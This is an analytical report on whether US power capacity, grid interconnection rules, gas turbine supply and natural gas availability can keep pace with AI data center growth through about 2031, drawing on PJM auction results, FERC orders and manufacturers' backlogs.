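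PJM's next auction, in July 2026, went no better. The table combines its results, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), with those of the previous auction.

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak, implied by the requirement | 164.6 GW | 166.0 GW |
| Accredited capacity required | 152.4 GW | 156.0 GW |
| Secured in the auction | 134.5 GW | 138.3 GW |
| Committed by self-supplying utilities | 11.3 GW | 10.9 GW |
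| Shortfall | 6.5 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Reserve margin in the auction | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Price per megawatt-day | $333.44 | $325.00 |

The auction secured 3.8 GW more than the year before, but new plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 0.5 GW. Most of the increase came from a change in accreditation, which credited existing plants with more of their rated output, and from owners offering capacity they had previously held back. The change in accreditation also raised the requirement, so it did little to close the gap.

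Both auctions reached a price cap, which PJM had agreed to in order to keep customers' bills down. Lifting the cap in July's auction would have covered less than a fifth of the shortage, because owners offered only 1.3 GW above it. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, and a higher price might attract more plants in later years. It could do little for 2028, because PJM held the auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, too late for anyone to start building a large gas plant.

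PJM attributes the shortage mainly to bad timing. Owners closed about 54 GW of power plants in the region between 2011 and 2023, while demand was flat and new gas plants were replacing coal. Data centers arrived after the spare capacity was gone, and a gigawatt of new demand can appear in 12 to 18 months.

Critics blame the shortage on PJM's slow studies of new power plants. PJM replies that about 57 GW of projects have finished their studies and have signed or received connection agreements, while projects totaling 24 GW have canceled signed agreements since 2020. Local permits, equipment and financing now hold up more plants than the studies do. This reply is persuasive about new projects but less so about the present shortage. Any plant due to open by June 2027 probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, under the old process, and some of the canceled projects may have failed because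 they waited so long.

Other regions face similar trouble. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent. In its 2025 long-term assessment, it flagged 13 of its 23 assessment areas for possible capacity shortfalls over the next decade, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

A data center can connect to a grid that is short of generating capacity if the necessary wires and transformers are in place, and every customer then shares the added risk. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads it could not serve reliably, but FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reported. A particular site can't open without its grid equipment, but a shortage of power plants delays AI mainly if regulators make new data centers wait or cut back.

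### Why solar and batteries count for less as they spread

Solar panels and batteries are quicker to build than gas plants, and developers are adding a lot of both. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect them to add more than 20 GW of each per year, measured by rated capacity. These additions contribute far less than that to headroom, and their contribution shrinks as more solar and batteries join the grid.

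Solar farms in a region all produce at about the same time. The first ones help to meet demand on summer afternoons, when air conditioning use peaks. Once there are enough of them, the hours with the highest risk of a shortage move to the evening, when another solar farm adds almost nothing. In Texas, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 percent of the price in the day's most expensive hour in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025, according to Works in Progress, as peak solar output rose from 4 GW to nearly 30 GW. In some congested parts of the state, planners now give new solar no credit when they work out how much dependable capacity they need.

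PJM also expects its winter peak to grow faster than its summer peak. That is a problem because cold-weather demand is often highest around dawn, when solar farms produce little.

Batteries can move solar power into the evening, but they run out. Suppose a region is short of power for four hours each evening. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours holds 4 gigawatt-hours, so it can supply 1 GW for the whole shortage and is credited as 1 GW of capacity. Adding more batteries flattens the peak, so the remaining shortage is smaller but lasts longer. If it lasts six hours, the next battery has to spread the same 4 gigawatt-hours over six hours and supplies only 0.67 GW. At eight hours it supplies 0.5 GW. Batteries that last eight hours get more credit at first, but their credit also falls as the region adds more of them.

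Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tracked about 40,000 generating units, forecast when new ones would open, and counted only the share of each unit's capacity likely to be accredited in its region. They expect the United States to add barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect gas additions to stay below 10 GW a year until 2028 because satellite images show too few gas plants in late construction. SemiAnalysis also expects 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone, and the new generating capacity has to serve homes and factories too.

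On these figures, national headroom is already close to zero and becomes negative in 2027. The downward trend is credible because PJM's auctions already show a shortage for that year. The exact date depends on reserve targets that planners can change and on demand forecasts that have often been wrong. The national total also hides regional differences. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that skilled developers still find "hidden" headroom that utilities have overlooked.

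### Data centers that cut back at peak hours

The main reply to this argument is that capacity runs short for only a few hours a year. Utilities build plants and lines for the highest peak, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. A data center that used less grid power during peak hours could connect without adding to the peak. It might do this by delaying work, moving it to another site, or running on batteries or backup generators.

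*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known estimate of how much load could connect this way. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. They assumed each region could serve demand up to its highest past summer or winter peak at any hour of that season. They then added a constant new load and reduced it whenever total demand would have passed the old peak. The curtailment rate is the electricity the new load gives up, as a share of what it would have used in a year without cuts.

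| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could accept | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A curtailment rate of 0.5 percent equals about 44 hours a year at zero power. The Duke study spreads the cuts over 177 hours, so the average reduction is about a quarter of the load. If data centers grow as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, 98 GW would supply nearly all the new ones through 2028.

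The averages don't show what happens when ordinary demand returns to its old peak. The grid then has no room for the new load, which has to drop to zero. Software that slows some jobs can't cut it that far, so the owner would have to shut the site down or switch to batteries or generators. SemiAnalysis reports that some new AI sites, including many of Meta's, have no backup generators.

The Duke estimate also leaves out the limits of local power lines. A region may have plenty of spare capacity while the line to a particular substation is full. Norris and colleagues did not model plant failures or the time plants need to start up. Their method works best when shortages are brief and separate, but a winter storm can raise heating demand and disable gas plants across several states for days. A data center could then have to cut its power use for a long time, with little chance of moving its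 work to a neighboring region. Ordinary growth in demand since 2024 has also used some of the spare capacity, so 98 GW is best read as an upper estimate of what the grid could take.

A newer simulation by Wu and colleagues accounts for the limits of individual transmission lines. It modeled a year of operation for three data centers on a standard test network with 118 connection points. The network could host 4.6 GW of data centers with fixed demand. Delaying batch jobs, which have no user waiting for an answer, raised that by 21 percent. Sending users' requests to whichever site had spare transmission raised it by 5 percent. Doing both raised it by 34 percent, to 6.2 GW, because each method helped where the other could not. The result shows that flexibility can still help when lines are the limit, although the network is artificial and the model planned the whole year's work with more knowledge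 than a real operator would have.

Field trials have been much smaller. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 percent for three hours while protecting its most urgent jobs. The reduction was about as deep as the average in the Duke study's 0.5 percent case, and it lasted longer. But the cluster probably drew less than half a megawatt, about a thousandth of what a 500 MW site draws. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes another test, in which the data center company Verrus used a 70 MW test site to show that cooling, batteries and other equipment besides GPUs could respond quickly to the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute is running further trials with Google, Nvidia, Oracle and several utilities. These tests suggest that short, partial reductions are practical, but they give little evidence about whether a gigawatt campus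 could shut down on a freezing morning.

### New rules for connecting

Flexibility speeds up a connection only if planners take it into account. By default, they assume every large user will draw full power when demand peaks, and design upgrades for that case. A data center can install batteries and still have to pay for line capacity it would never use. Grid operators and regulators spent 2026 trying to change this, with more success in Texas than elsewhere.

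ERCOT's board approved two new kinds of connection in June 2026, as part of the Batch Zero process. Both set a maximum that the site may draw from the grid, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain:

- **Capped withdrawal.** A site with its own new generators accepts a permanent limit. A 1,000 MW data center might never take more than 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT says this does not shorten the connection process, but it lets more of the site start within the limits of existing lines.
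- **Interruptible withdrawal.** A site needs no generators and connects at full size, but ERCOT can order it to use less whenever lines are overloaded. A 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW. The restriction ends once the utility has built the missing lines.

The interruptible connection most closely matches the Duke proposal, with the advantage that ERCOT controls the reduction directly and can respond to trouble on a particular line. In September 2026, Texas regulators also dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). But the governor's audit has paused new approvals, so few developers can have used the new options yet.

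PJM's best-known reform, the Expedited Interconnection Track, is for power plants. FERC approved it in June 2026, and it accepts up to ten projects a year until the end of 2027. Each project must have at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and a commitment from its state to speed up siting. PJM expects projects to sign connection agreements in about ten months. If all 20 places go to plants of the minimum size, they will add 5 GW, less than the shortage in the July auction. Larger plants would add more, but supporters expect projects to take up to 36 months to start running, so the track can add little capacity before 2029. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, was among those who worried that ten projects a year were too few.

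PJM has struggled to get FERC to accept its rules for connecting data centers. It proposed to connect large loads sooner if they either brought new power plants with them or accepted cuts to their power when the system was short. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that the rules on cuts intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in one year. Pairing them makes sense because a data center next to a new plant may need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

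PJM has made more progress with data centers built beside power plants. FERC ordered it to offer them three new kinds of transmission service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). One lets a site draw interruptible power until its network upgrades are finished. Another lets it reserve a fixed amount of grid power, and the third lets it take power only when the grid has some to spare.

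In August, PJM also asked FERC to approve a special auction to buy new capacity and reduce the shortage, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. New plants would still face the usual waits for equipment and permits.

There is no national rule for connecting large loads. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider one, but FERC chose to work region by region. On June 18, 2026, it ordered each of the six grid operators it oversees to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. The order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), treats a large load as a new customer of 50 MW or more and calls for services suited to users that can limit their demand. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority.

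These orders did not change any rules by themselves, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. The operators filed their proposals in November, and several included rules on flexible demand. FERC has kept the original rulemaking open for regions without such an operator, including much of the Southeast and West, according to the law firm White & Case.

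### How much flexible load exists

There appears to be no public total for data centers that have signed contracts to cut their demand. The nearest figure covers all types of customers, so data centers can account for only part of it. In PJM's July 2026 auction, customers offered 7.7 GW of demand reductions, slightly less than the 7.9 GW offered the year before, even though the price was close to a record. PJM would need to cut its forecast peak by a little over 7 GW to eliminate the 2028/29 shortage. Data centers could do that by agreeing to cut, at peak times, about a quarter of the 30 GW that PJM expects them to add to the peak between 2024 and 2030.

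Losing some computing costs much less than a delay. A one-gigawatt data center that earns $10 billion a year would lose roughly $50 million if it gave up 0.5 percent of its electricity, while waiting another year for a full connection would cost it $10 billion. AI companies also tolerate more interruptions than they used to. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta targets only 99 percent availability at many of its own AI data centers. That allows 88 hours of downtime a year, about twice the 44 hours that a 0.5 percent cut in electricity would equal, although ordinary breakdowns would also count toward the 88 hours.

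Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could easily free up tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow uptake. Many AI companies rent their data centers, so the landlord who signs the grid agreement may have no right to pause the tenant's work. Lenders and tenants also want to know how often and for how long the data center will have to cut its power use, which a utility can't promise.

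Trust is also a problem for grid planners. They won't approve a connection based on flexibility they can't verify, and data center operators lack the records to prove how their sites will behave, as CSIS explains. Its author, Arushi Sharma Frank, advises Emerald AI and so has an interest in wider adoption of flexible demand, but the difficulty is real because the grid operator may have to cut off other customers if a 500 MW site fails to reduce its demand when ordered. A few years of reliable performance would settle much of the doubt, but developers choosing sites in 2026 have to decide before that record exists.

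## How long is the wait for gas turbines?

Utilities and data center owners that build gas plants compete for the same turbines. Three companies make most of the large ones: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. By July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

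### Types of turbine

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor forces air into a chamber where gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins rows of blades on a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator.

Most large gas plants use heavy-duty turbines. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust goes up the chimney at around 600°C. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. Suppose the gas turbine burns 1,000 MW of fuel and turns 43 percent of it into electricity, or 430 MW. The other 570 MW leaves mostly as hot exhaust. If the steam system turns 35 percent of that 570 MW into electricity, it adds about 200 MW and raises the plant's efficiency to 63 percent.

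Aeroderivative turbines are smaller turbines adapted from aircraft engines. They arrive largely assembled and can reach full power within about ten minutes. The figures below are approximate, and the building times leave out the wait for the turbine.

| Plant | Output per gas turbine | Efficiency | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty, simple cycle | 50 to 450 MW | 35 to 43% | 1 to 2 years |
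| Heavy-duty, combined cycle | 75 to 650 MW | 55 to 64% | 2 to 3 years |
| Aeroderivative, simple cycle | 30 to 100 MW | 36 to 43% | A few months to a year |

These efficiencies follow the turbine makers' convention of not counting the heat that escapes in water vapor. Including it would lower each figure by about a tenth.

Combined-cycle plants make the best use of scarce gas turbines, because adding a steam turbine increases a plant's electricity output by nearly half. But they take the longest to build. A developer in a hurry can run the gas turbine alone at first and add the steam equipment later.

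A 500 MW data center could get most of its power from one large turbine, but it would lose that power whenever the turbine stopped. Ten 50 MW aeroderivative turbines and a few spares would avoid this at a higher price per kilowatt. GE Vernova confirmed the price difference on its October 2025 investor call, according to Statementdog's transcript, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

### Parts that limit production

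The blades just behind the burners are the hardest parts to make. In the most advanced turbines, the gas there reaches about 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. Cooler air flowing through narrow passages inside the blades and an insulating ceramic coating on their surface keep them from melting.

A foundry forms the passages by pouring molten metal around a ceramic core, then dissolving the core once the metal has set. For the most demanding blades, it also cools the metal slowly enough for the whole blade to grow as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. Only a handful of foundries can make such blades in large numbers, and they also supply the makers of jet engines. Turbines already in service need new blades every few years, which adds to the demand.

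The discs and shafts at the center of a large turbine are another obstacle. Each starts as a huge block of metal that a press squeezes into shape. Few companies own presses big enough, and those companies also make parts for steam turbines and nuclear plants.

Turbine makers also need skilled machinists, welders and test engineers, who take years to train. So a company can build a new assembly hall in a year or two and still produce few extra turbines. Before a foundry can supply blades, it must prove that they will last for thousands of hours, since one broken blade can wreck a turbine.

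### What the makers report

GE Vernova publishes the most detail. Its orders and reservations totaled 62 GW at the end of September 2025, according to GE Vernova (2025). Nine months later, the total had reached 116 GW, and the company expected at least 125 GW by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). By early November, it expected at least 130 GW, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

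Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW at the end of June 2026 and quoted lead times of three years or more. The company booked 15 GW of new orders that quarter and shipped 6 GW. At that pace, it would ship 24 GW a year and clear the backlog in 2.9 years, close to the wait it quotes. But new orders exceeded shipments by 9 GW, and each such quarter would lengthen the queue by over four months at the same rate of output.

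The companies' autumn results are harder to use because the headline figures are in money and include products other than gas turbines. Siemens Energy's backlog of €164 billion at the end of September includes grid equipment and wind turbines. GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog includes $93 billion of service work. GE Vernova's total orders in the third quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*), but its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*).

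Mitsubishi Heavy is also expanding, with a plan announced in 2025 to double its gas turbine production capacity within two years. That would help customers of all three makers, because a buyer who gets a turbine from Mitsubishi Heavy no longer needs one from GE Vernova or Siemens Energy.

### Orders, reservations and data centers

GE Vernova's 116 GW includes both firm orders and slot reservations. A firm order is a contract for a particular machine. A slot reservation is a paid place in the production queue, which the buyer can turn into an order once it has settled the site, permits and financing. A buyer that withdraws normally loses its deposit, but the deposit is a small part of the turbine's price.

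In autumn 2025, the 62 GW total consisted of 29 GW of firm orders and 33 GW of reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). If the proportions were the same in July 2026, about 54 GW of the 116 GW was firm and 62 GW was reserved. The proportions may have changed, because reservations become orders while new buyers reserve later slots.

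Because buyers put down a deposit, reservations are better evidence of demand than the requests in the Texas grid queue, but they can still include duplicates. A developer that isn't sure which of its projects will go ahead may reserve turbines for all of them, especially if it expects to sell any slot it doesn't need.

Data centers account for a minority of these purchases, but the exact share is unclear. About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data center operators, ServerNews reported. Their share of purchases could be higher, because a large data center company may buy far more than the average utility. In October 2025, the largest cloud companies held about a third of paid reservations, according to the news summary site Particle News. That is about 11 GW of the 33 GW total.

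Both figures leave out turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers. A utility in Virginia or Georgia may order turbines mainly because of data centers without naming one as the customer, so AI probably accounts for more of the queue than the direct purchases suggest. Even without AI, though, replacing old coal plants and supplying growing economies abroad would keep turbine factories busy.

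### Working out the wait

The simplest estimate divides the backlog by yearly output:

Wait = gigawatts under contract ÷ gigawatts produced per year

GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, building 116 GW would take 5.8 years, until spring 2032. The company was offering turbines for 2031 because it expects output to rise to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

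If output rises evenly between those targets, GE Vernova would deliver 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 22 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030. That adds up to 113 GW, so it would deliver the last of the 116 GW in early 2031. The planned expansion would shorten the wait by a little over a year.

Cancellations could shorten it further. The table shows when GE Vernova would finish the 116 GW under different assumptions, with reservations at 62 GW.

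| Assumption | Last delivery |
|---|---|
| Output stays at 20 GW a year | Spring 2032 |
| Output grows as planned | Early 2031 |
| Output grows, and buyers give up a quarter of the reservations | Summer 2030 |
| Output grows, and buyers give up all the reservations | Late 2028 |

The last case is extremely unlikely, but it shows how much of the wait depends on customers who have not placed a firm order. Losing a quarter of the reservations is more plausible, but would shorten the wait by only about six months. A delay at the foundries could cancel that gain.

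New sales lengthen the queue. If the total reaches 130 GW at the end of 2026, as GE Vernova expects, the company would finish building those turbines in late 2031 under the same production plan. Six months of sales would therefore push the end of the queue back by about ten months.

Each turbine model has its own production schedule, so there is no single queue. A customer may prefer a later slot because its site won't be ready, and one who needs a turbine urgently can buy an earlier customer's slot. A resale doesn't add any turbines, but it can bring one into use sooner if it would otherwise have sat in storage while its owner waited for a permit. If the original buyer cancels instead, the manufacturer can offer the slot to someone else or move later customers forward.

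### Prices

GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50 percent higher than in 2025. By the third quarter, prices for its gas equipment orders had risen more than 20 percent since the end of 2025. A year earlier, the company had told investors that new reservations carried higher prices and profit margins than its existing orders.

The average price per kilowatt rose by nearly half in one year. A shift toward aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt, could account for part of that rise, but the rise is probably too large for that to be the only cause. Buyers are paying more because they have few alternatives.

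An AI company can afford higher turbine prices more easily than most buyers. For example, if 1 GW of turbines costs $600 million ($600 per kilowatt), a 50 percent increase adds $300 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 1 GW of AI computing earns at least $10 billion a year. At that rate, about 11 days of revenue would cover the increase. A utility has to justify the same increase to a state regulator and recover it from its customers over decades.

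High prices can move turbines toward AI without shortening the overall wait, because the number of turbines that factories can finish by 2028 stays nearly the same. If a cloud company buys a 2028 slot from a utility, its data center opens sooner, but the utility may have to keep an old plant running or go into the next few summers with less reserve capacity.

### Why makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have been through a boom like this before. In the US, annual additions of gas plants peaked at close to 60 GW in 2002. Many buyers were independent power companies that had borrowed heavily and had no guaranteed customers. The country ended up with too many plants, gas prices rose, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in late 2001 frightened lenders. Buyers canceled orders and tried to resell turbines they had never unpacked. Mirant, a large power company, filed for bankruptcy in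 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

A second slump came in the 2010s as solar and wind power became cheaper. In November 2017, Siemens, which then owned what is now Siemens Energy, said that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year but that demand would settle at around 110. It announced plans to cut about 6,900 jobs. A few weeks later General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. Some of the workers the industry now needs left in those years.

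A factory that opens in 2029 needs orders well into the 2030s to pay for itself. Makers that add too little capacity lose some sales but charge more for each turbine, while adding too much lowers prices and may force them to close plants again. Foundries face the same risk, and turbine makers could also cancel orders for parts before a new furnace has earned back its cost.

Turbine makers have the money to expand, but two of them have chosen to return large sums to shareholders during the shortage. GE Vernova raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast to between $16 billion and $17 billion and doubled its share buyback limit to $20 billion, Phillips reported. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin in its 2026 fiscal year and announced a further share buyback of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

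Turbine makers couldn't end the shortage just by spending more on factories, because castings and trained workers would still be scarce. GE Vernova plans to raise production from 20 GW to 30 GW a year, a 50 percent increase in about four years. But the makers are clearly planning for less growth than their customers say they want. Data center owners would take on some of the risk that now discourages expansion if they promised to buy turbines for ten years instead of reserving a few at a time.

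### Will demand last?

Siemens Energy's managers think demand for turbines could stay high through 2035. They told analysts in November 2026 that orders were coming from many industries with long-term growth ahead, and that the US midterm elections were unlikely to slow purchases by data centers (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They have a strong interest in saying this, because customers who expect a long shortage will order early and accept high prices.

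SemiAnalysis has raised the possibility that orders will peak temporarily and more turbines will come up for resale. *Siemens Energy Aktie* (2026) reported that the research firm AlsterResearch still recommended selling Siemens Energy shares after the company's record results. That recommendation is only weak evidence that the queue will shorten, because a share can be overpriced even if the company sells every turbine it makes.

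GE Vernova's own forecast does imply a slowdown, unless the company beats it. Its total grew by 16 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Reaching the forecast of at least 130 GW by the end of the year would take only 14 GW of growth over the whole second half. At that rate, sales would still exceed production, but by about half as much per quarter as in the spring.

Orders may have slowed for at least two reasons. Buyers may have secured most of what they need, or they may have decided that a turbine in 2031 comes too late to be useful and bought engines, fuel cells or steam plants instead. In the first case, prices should soon stop rising and more slots should come up for resale. In the second, turbines for early delivery should stay expensive while makers struggle to fill slots for the 2030s. The price increases reported so far fit the second explanation better, but prices often react late,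 and GE Vernova agreed to many of those increases before orders slowed.

The two forecasts also conflict less than they seem to, because orders can peak years before deliveries do. If GE Vernova sold nothing for a year but its customers kept their reservations, its factories would still have work until about 2031. For anyone waiting for a turbine, the number of reservations that become firm orders matters more than when orders peak. A fall in AI spending would matter most, because it would discourage new buyers and lead existing ones to give up their places.

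### New makers and used machines

Long waits have brought smaller manufacturers into the US market. Italy's Ansaldo Energia returned in 2026, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US turbine orders, ServerNews reported. In October 2025 Doosan sold two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company and promised to deliver them by the end of 2026. It could offer such a short wait because it had few earlier customers, an advantage that will shrink as it takes more orders.

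Doosan developed its large turbine only in the 2010s, so buyers have less evidence of how it will perform over 20 or 30 years. This matters more to a lender or a utility than to an AI company that mainly needs power in the next few years.

Aircraft engines are another source. The US company ProEnergy rebuilds retired jet engines as generators of about 48 MW each. Boom Supersonic, a startup developing a passenger jet, announced in December 2025 that the data center developer Crusoe had ordered 1.21 GW of its new 42 MW turbines. At the time, Boom had not yet shown that it could manufacture turbines in quantity.

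Buyers can also move turbines from retired power plants, but a large European turbine usually can't simply be connected to the US grid. The US grid runs at 60 cycles per second and Europe's at 50. A large turbine usually drives its generator directly, so it has to turn at 3,600 revolutions per minute in the United States and 3,000 in Europe. Smaller turbines often have a gearbox that adjusts the speed, which makes them easier to reuse.

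A used turbine may be available within months. It will probably burn more fuel than a new one and may need extra equipment to meet current pollution limits. If its blades are worn, the new owner has to buy castings from the same foundries that supply the makers of new turbines. The used market helps a site that needs 50 or 100 MW quickly, but it has too few suitable machines to replace a factory that makes 20 GW a year.

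### Plants due in 2027 and 2028

A gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 will rarely be running by 2028. Siemens Energy has a wait of three years or more, so it would deliver in late 2029 at the earliest, and GE Vernova's next openings are in 2031. Buyers can prepare the foundations and grid connection in advance, but they must install and test the turbine after it arrives. A combined-cycle plant that receives its turbine in early 2031 may not reach full output until 2032.

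Most of the gas plants due to open in 2027 and 2028 therefore depend on turbines ordered in 2025 or earlier. By October 2025, GE Vernova had sold most of its production slots through 2028, according to Particle News. Combined-cycle plants due in mid-2028 would usually need their gas turbines by about mid-2027, so almost none of the latest orders will arrive in time. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast that new gas plants will add less than 10 GW of accredited capacity a year to the US grid until 2028.

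The United States as a whole is less constrained than that figure suggests. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together produce about 44 GW of turbines a year at their 2026 rates. Many of these go to other countries or to plants that will open later, and some go to data centers that will generate their own power. An AI company that reserved turbines in 2024 or 2025 may have enough for its next few sites, while a competitor that waited has to buy someone else's reservation or use smaller machines.

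## Could natural gas run short or cost too much?

Even a gas plant that has its turbines could have trouble getting fuel. The country might not produce enough gas, the pipelines near a site might be full, or gas might become too expensive to burn. A national shortage is unlikely in the next few years unless AI grows as fast as the highest forecasts. Full pipelines can delay individual sites for years. A high price would do little to slow AI, though it would hurt households and companies with thin profit margins.

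### How much gas would AI burn?

The amount depends on the plant's heat rate, which is the fuel it burns per unit of electricity. The industry measures gas by its energy content, in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu). A typical combined-cycle plant burns about 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. A 1 GW data center running constantly uses 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so its daily fuel is:

24,000 MWh × 7 MMBtu per MWh = 168,000 MMBtu

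A billion cubic feet (Bcf) of gas contains about 1.04 million MMBtu, so this is 0.16 Bcf a day. The energy data company Enverus uses a slightly lower figure, 0.14 Bcf, which would fit a more efficient plant or a data center that runs below full power. Simple-cycle plants burn roughly 10 MMBtu per megawatt-hour.

| Constant load | Gas per day, combined cycle | Share of 2026 US production | Gas per day, simple cycle |
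|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.16 Bcf | 0.14% | 0.23 Bcf |
| 20 GW | 3.2 Bcf | 2.9% | 4.6 Bcf |
| 50 GW | 8.1 Bcf | 7.2% | 11.6 Bcf |

The production figure comes from the November 2026 edition of the *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, the monthly forecast of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA expects US production to average 113.0 Bcf a day in 2026 and 117.6 in 2027, up from 107.6 in 2025. Fueling 20 GW would therefore take less gas than production is expected to add in one year.

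Fueling 50 GW of data centers would take less than two years' growth in gas production, but data centers have to compete for that growth with exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid so that tankers can carry it overseas. EIA expects US LNG exports to rise from 15.1 Bcf a day in 2025 to 19.0 in 2027. That increase would use 3.9 of the 10.0 Bcf of new daily production. The rest could fuel about 38 GW of data centers if no other new users took any of it.

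Most forecasts for 2030 fall within the range in the table. In *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand*, the consultancy PwC expects AI-related demand to grow from about 1.6 Bcf a day to between 5.2 and 8.0. *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas*, in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, gives a range of 3 to 6 Bcf a day for data centers. Total gas use by power plants may grow by less than either forecast. According to *Sibling Squabble*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter On Energy, Enverus expects US power plants to burn 35.0 Bcf a day in 2030, slightly less than in 2026, as solar farms and batteries replace gas elsewhere on the grid.

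These volumes look manageable because the forecasts assume moderate growth in data centers. SemiAnalysis expects far more, about 260 GW of new US data centers from 2026 through 2030. If they all ran on gas at 70 percent of capacity, they would burn about 29 Bcf a day, a quarter of current US production. Production has been growing by about 5 Bcf a day each year, so five years of growth would add about 25 Bcf a day, which would not be enough even if exports stopped growing. Some of those data centers will use other sources of power, but at that scale gas supply would become a serious problem.

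NCEA's *The Rise of AI* considers a case between these extremes. NCEA is an energy research center led by Mark Mills, who co-wrote the failed 1999 forecast of computing's electricity use. The paper estimates that 75 to 100 GW of new generation for AI would require US gas production to grow by 10 to 20 percent by 2030, and that LNG exports would require a further increase of about the same size. NCEA thinks the gas industry could meet both demands, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

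Gas producers can respond faster than turbine makers. A company can drill a shale well and connect it to an existing pipeline within months. But output from shale wells falls quickly, so producers have to keep drilling to maintain supply, and they will do so only if they expect buyers.

LNG terminals are a larger source of new demand for gas than data centers. By mid-2026, the United States had 20.5 Bcf a day of terminal capacity in operation and another 17.9 Bcf a day under construction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). At full output, the terminals under construction would use as much gas as about 110 GW of data centers. The government is also raising export limits for existing terminals. On December 1, it authorized one in Texas to export 15 percent more (*Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG*, 2026).

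### Full pipelines

A pipeline can carry only a certain amount of gas at a safe pressure. When a pipeline is full, gas can be almost worthless at one end and scarce at the other. In 2024, the price at the Waha trading hub in West Texas fell below zero on many days. Oil wells there also produce gas, and their owners chose to pay someone to take it rather than stop producing oil. Cheap gas in Texas doesn't help a power plant in New England, where prices can rise to several times the national level in a cold spell because the pipelines into the region are full.

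Which customers get gas on such days depends on their contracts. Utilities that supply homes usually pay for firm service, which guarantees them space in the pipeline. Many power plants save money by buying interruptible service, which the pipeline company can cut off when space runs out. With interruptible service, a data center that makes its own power would lose its fuel during a freeze, when the grid is least able to supply power instead. Its owner therefore needs firm service, which requires more pipeline if existing customers have already reserved all the space.

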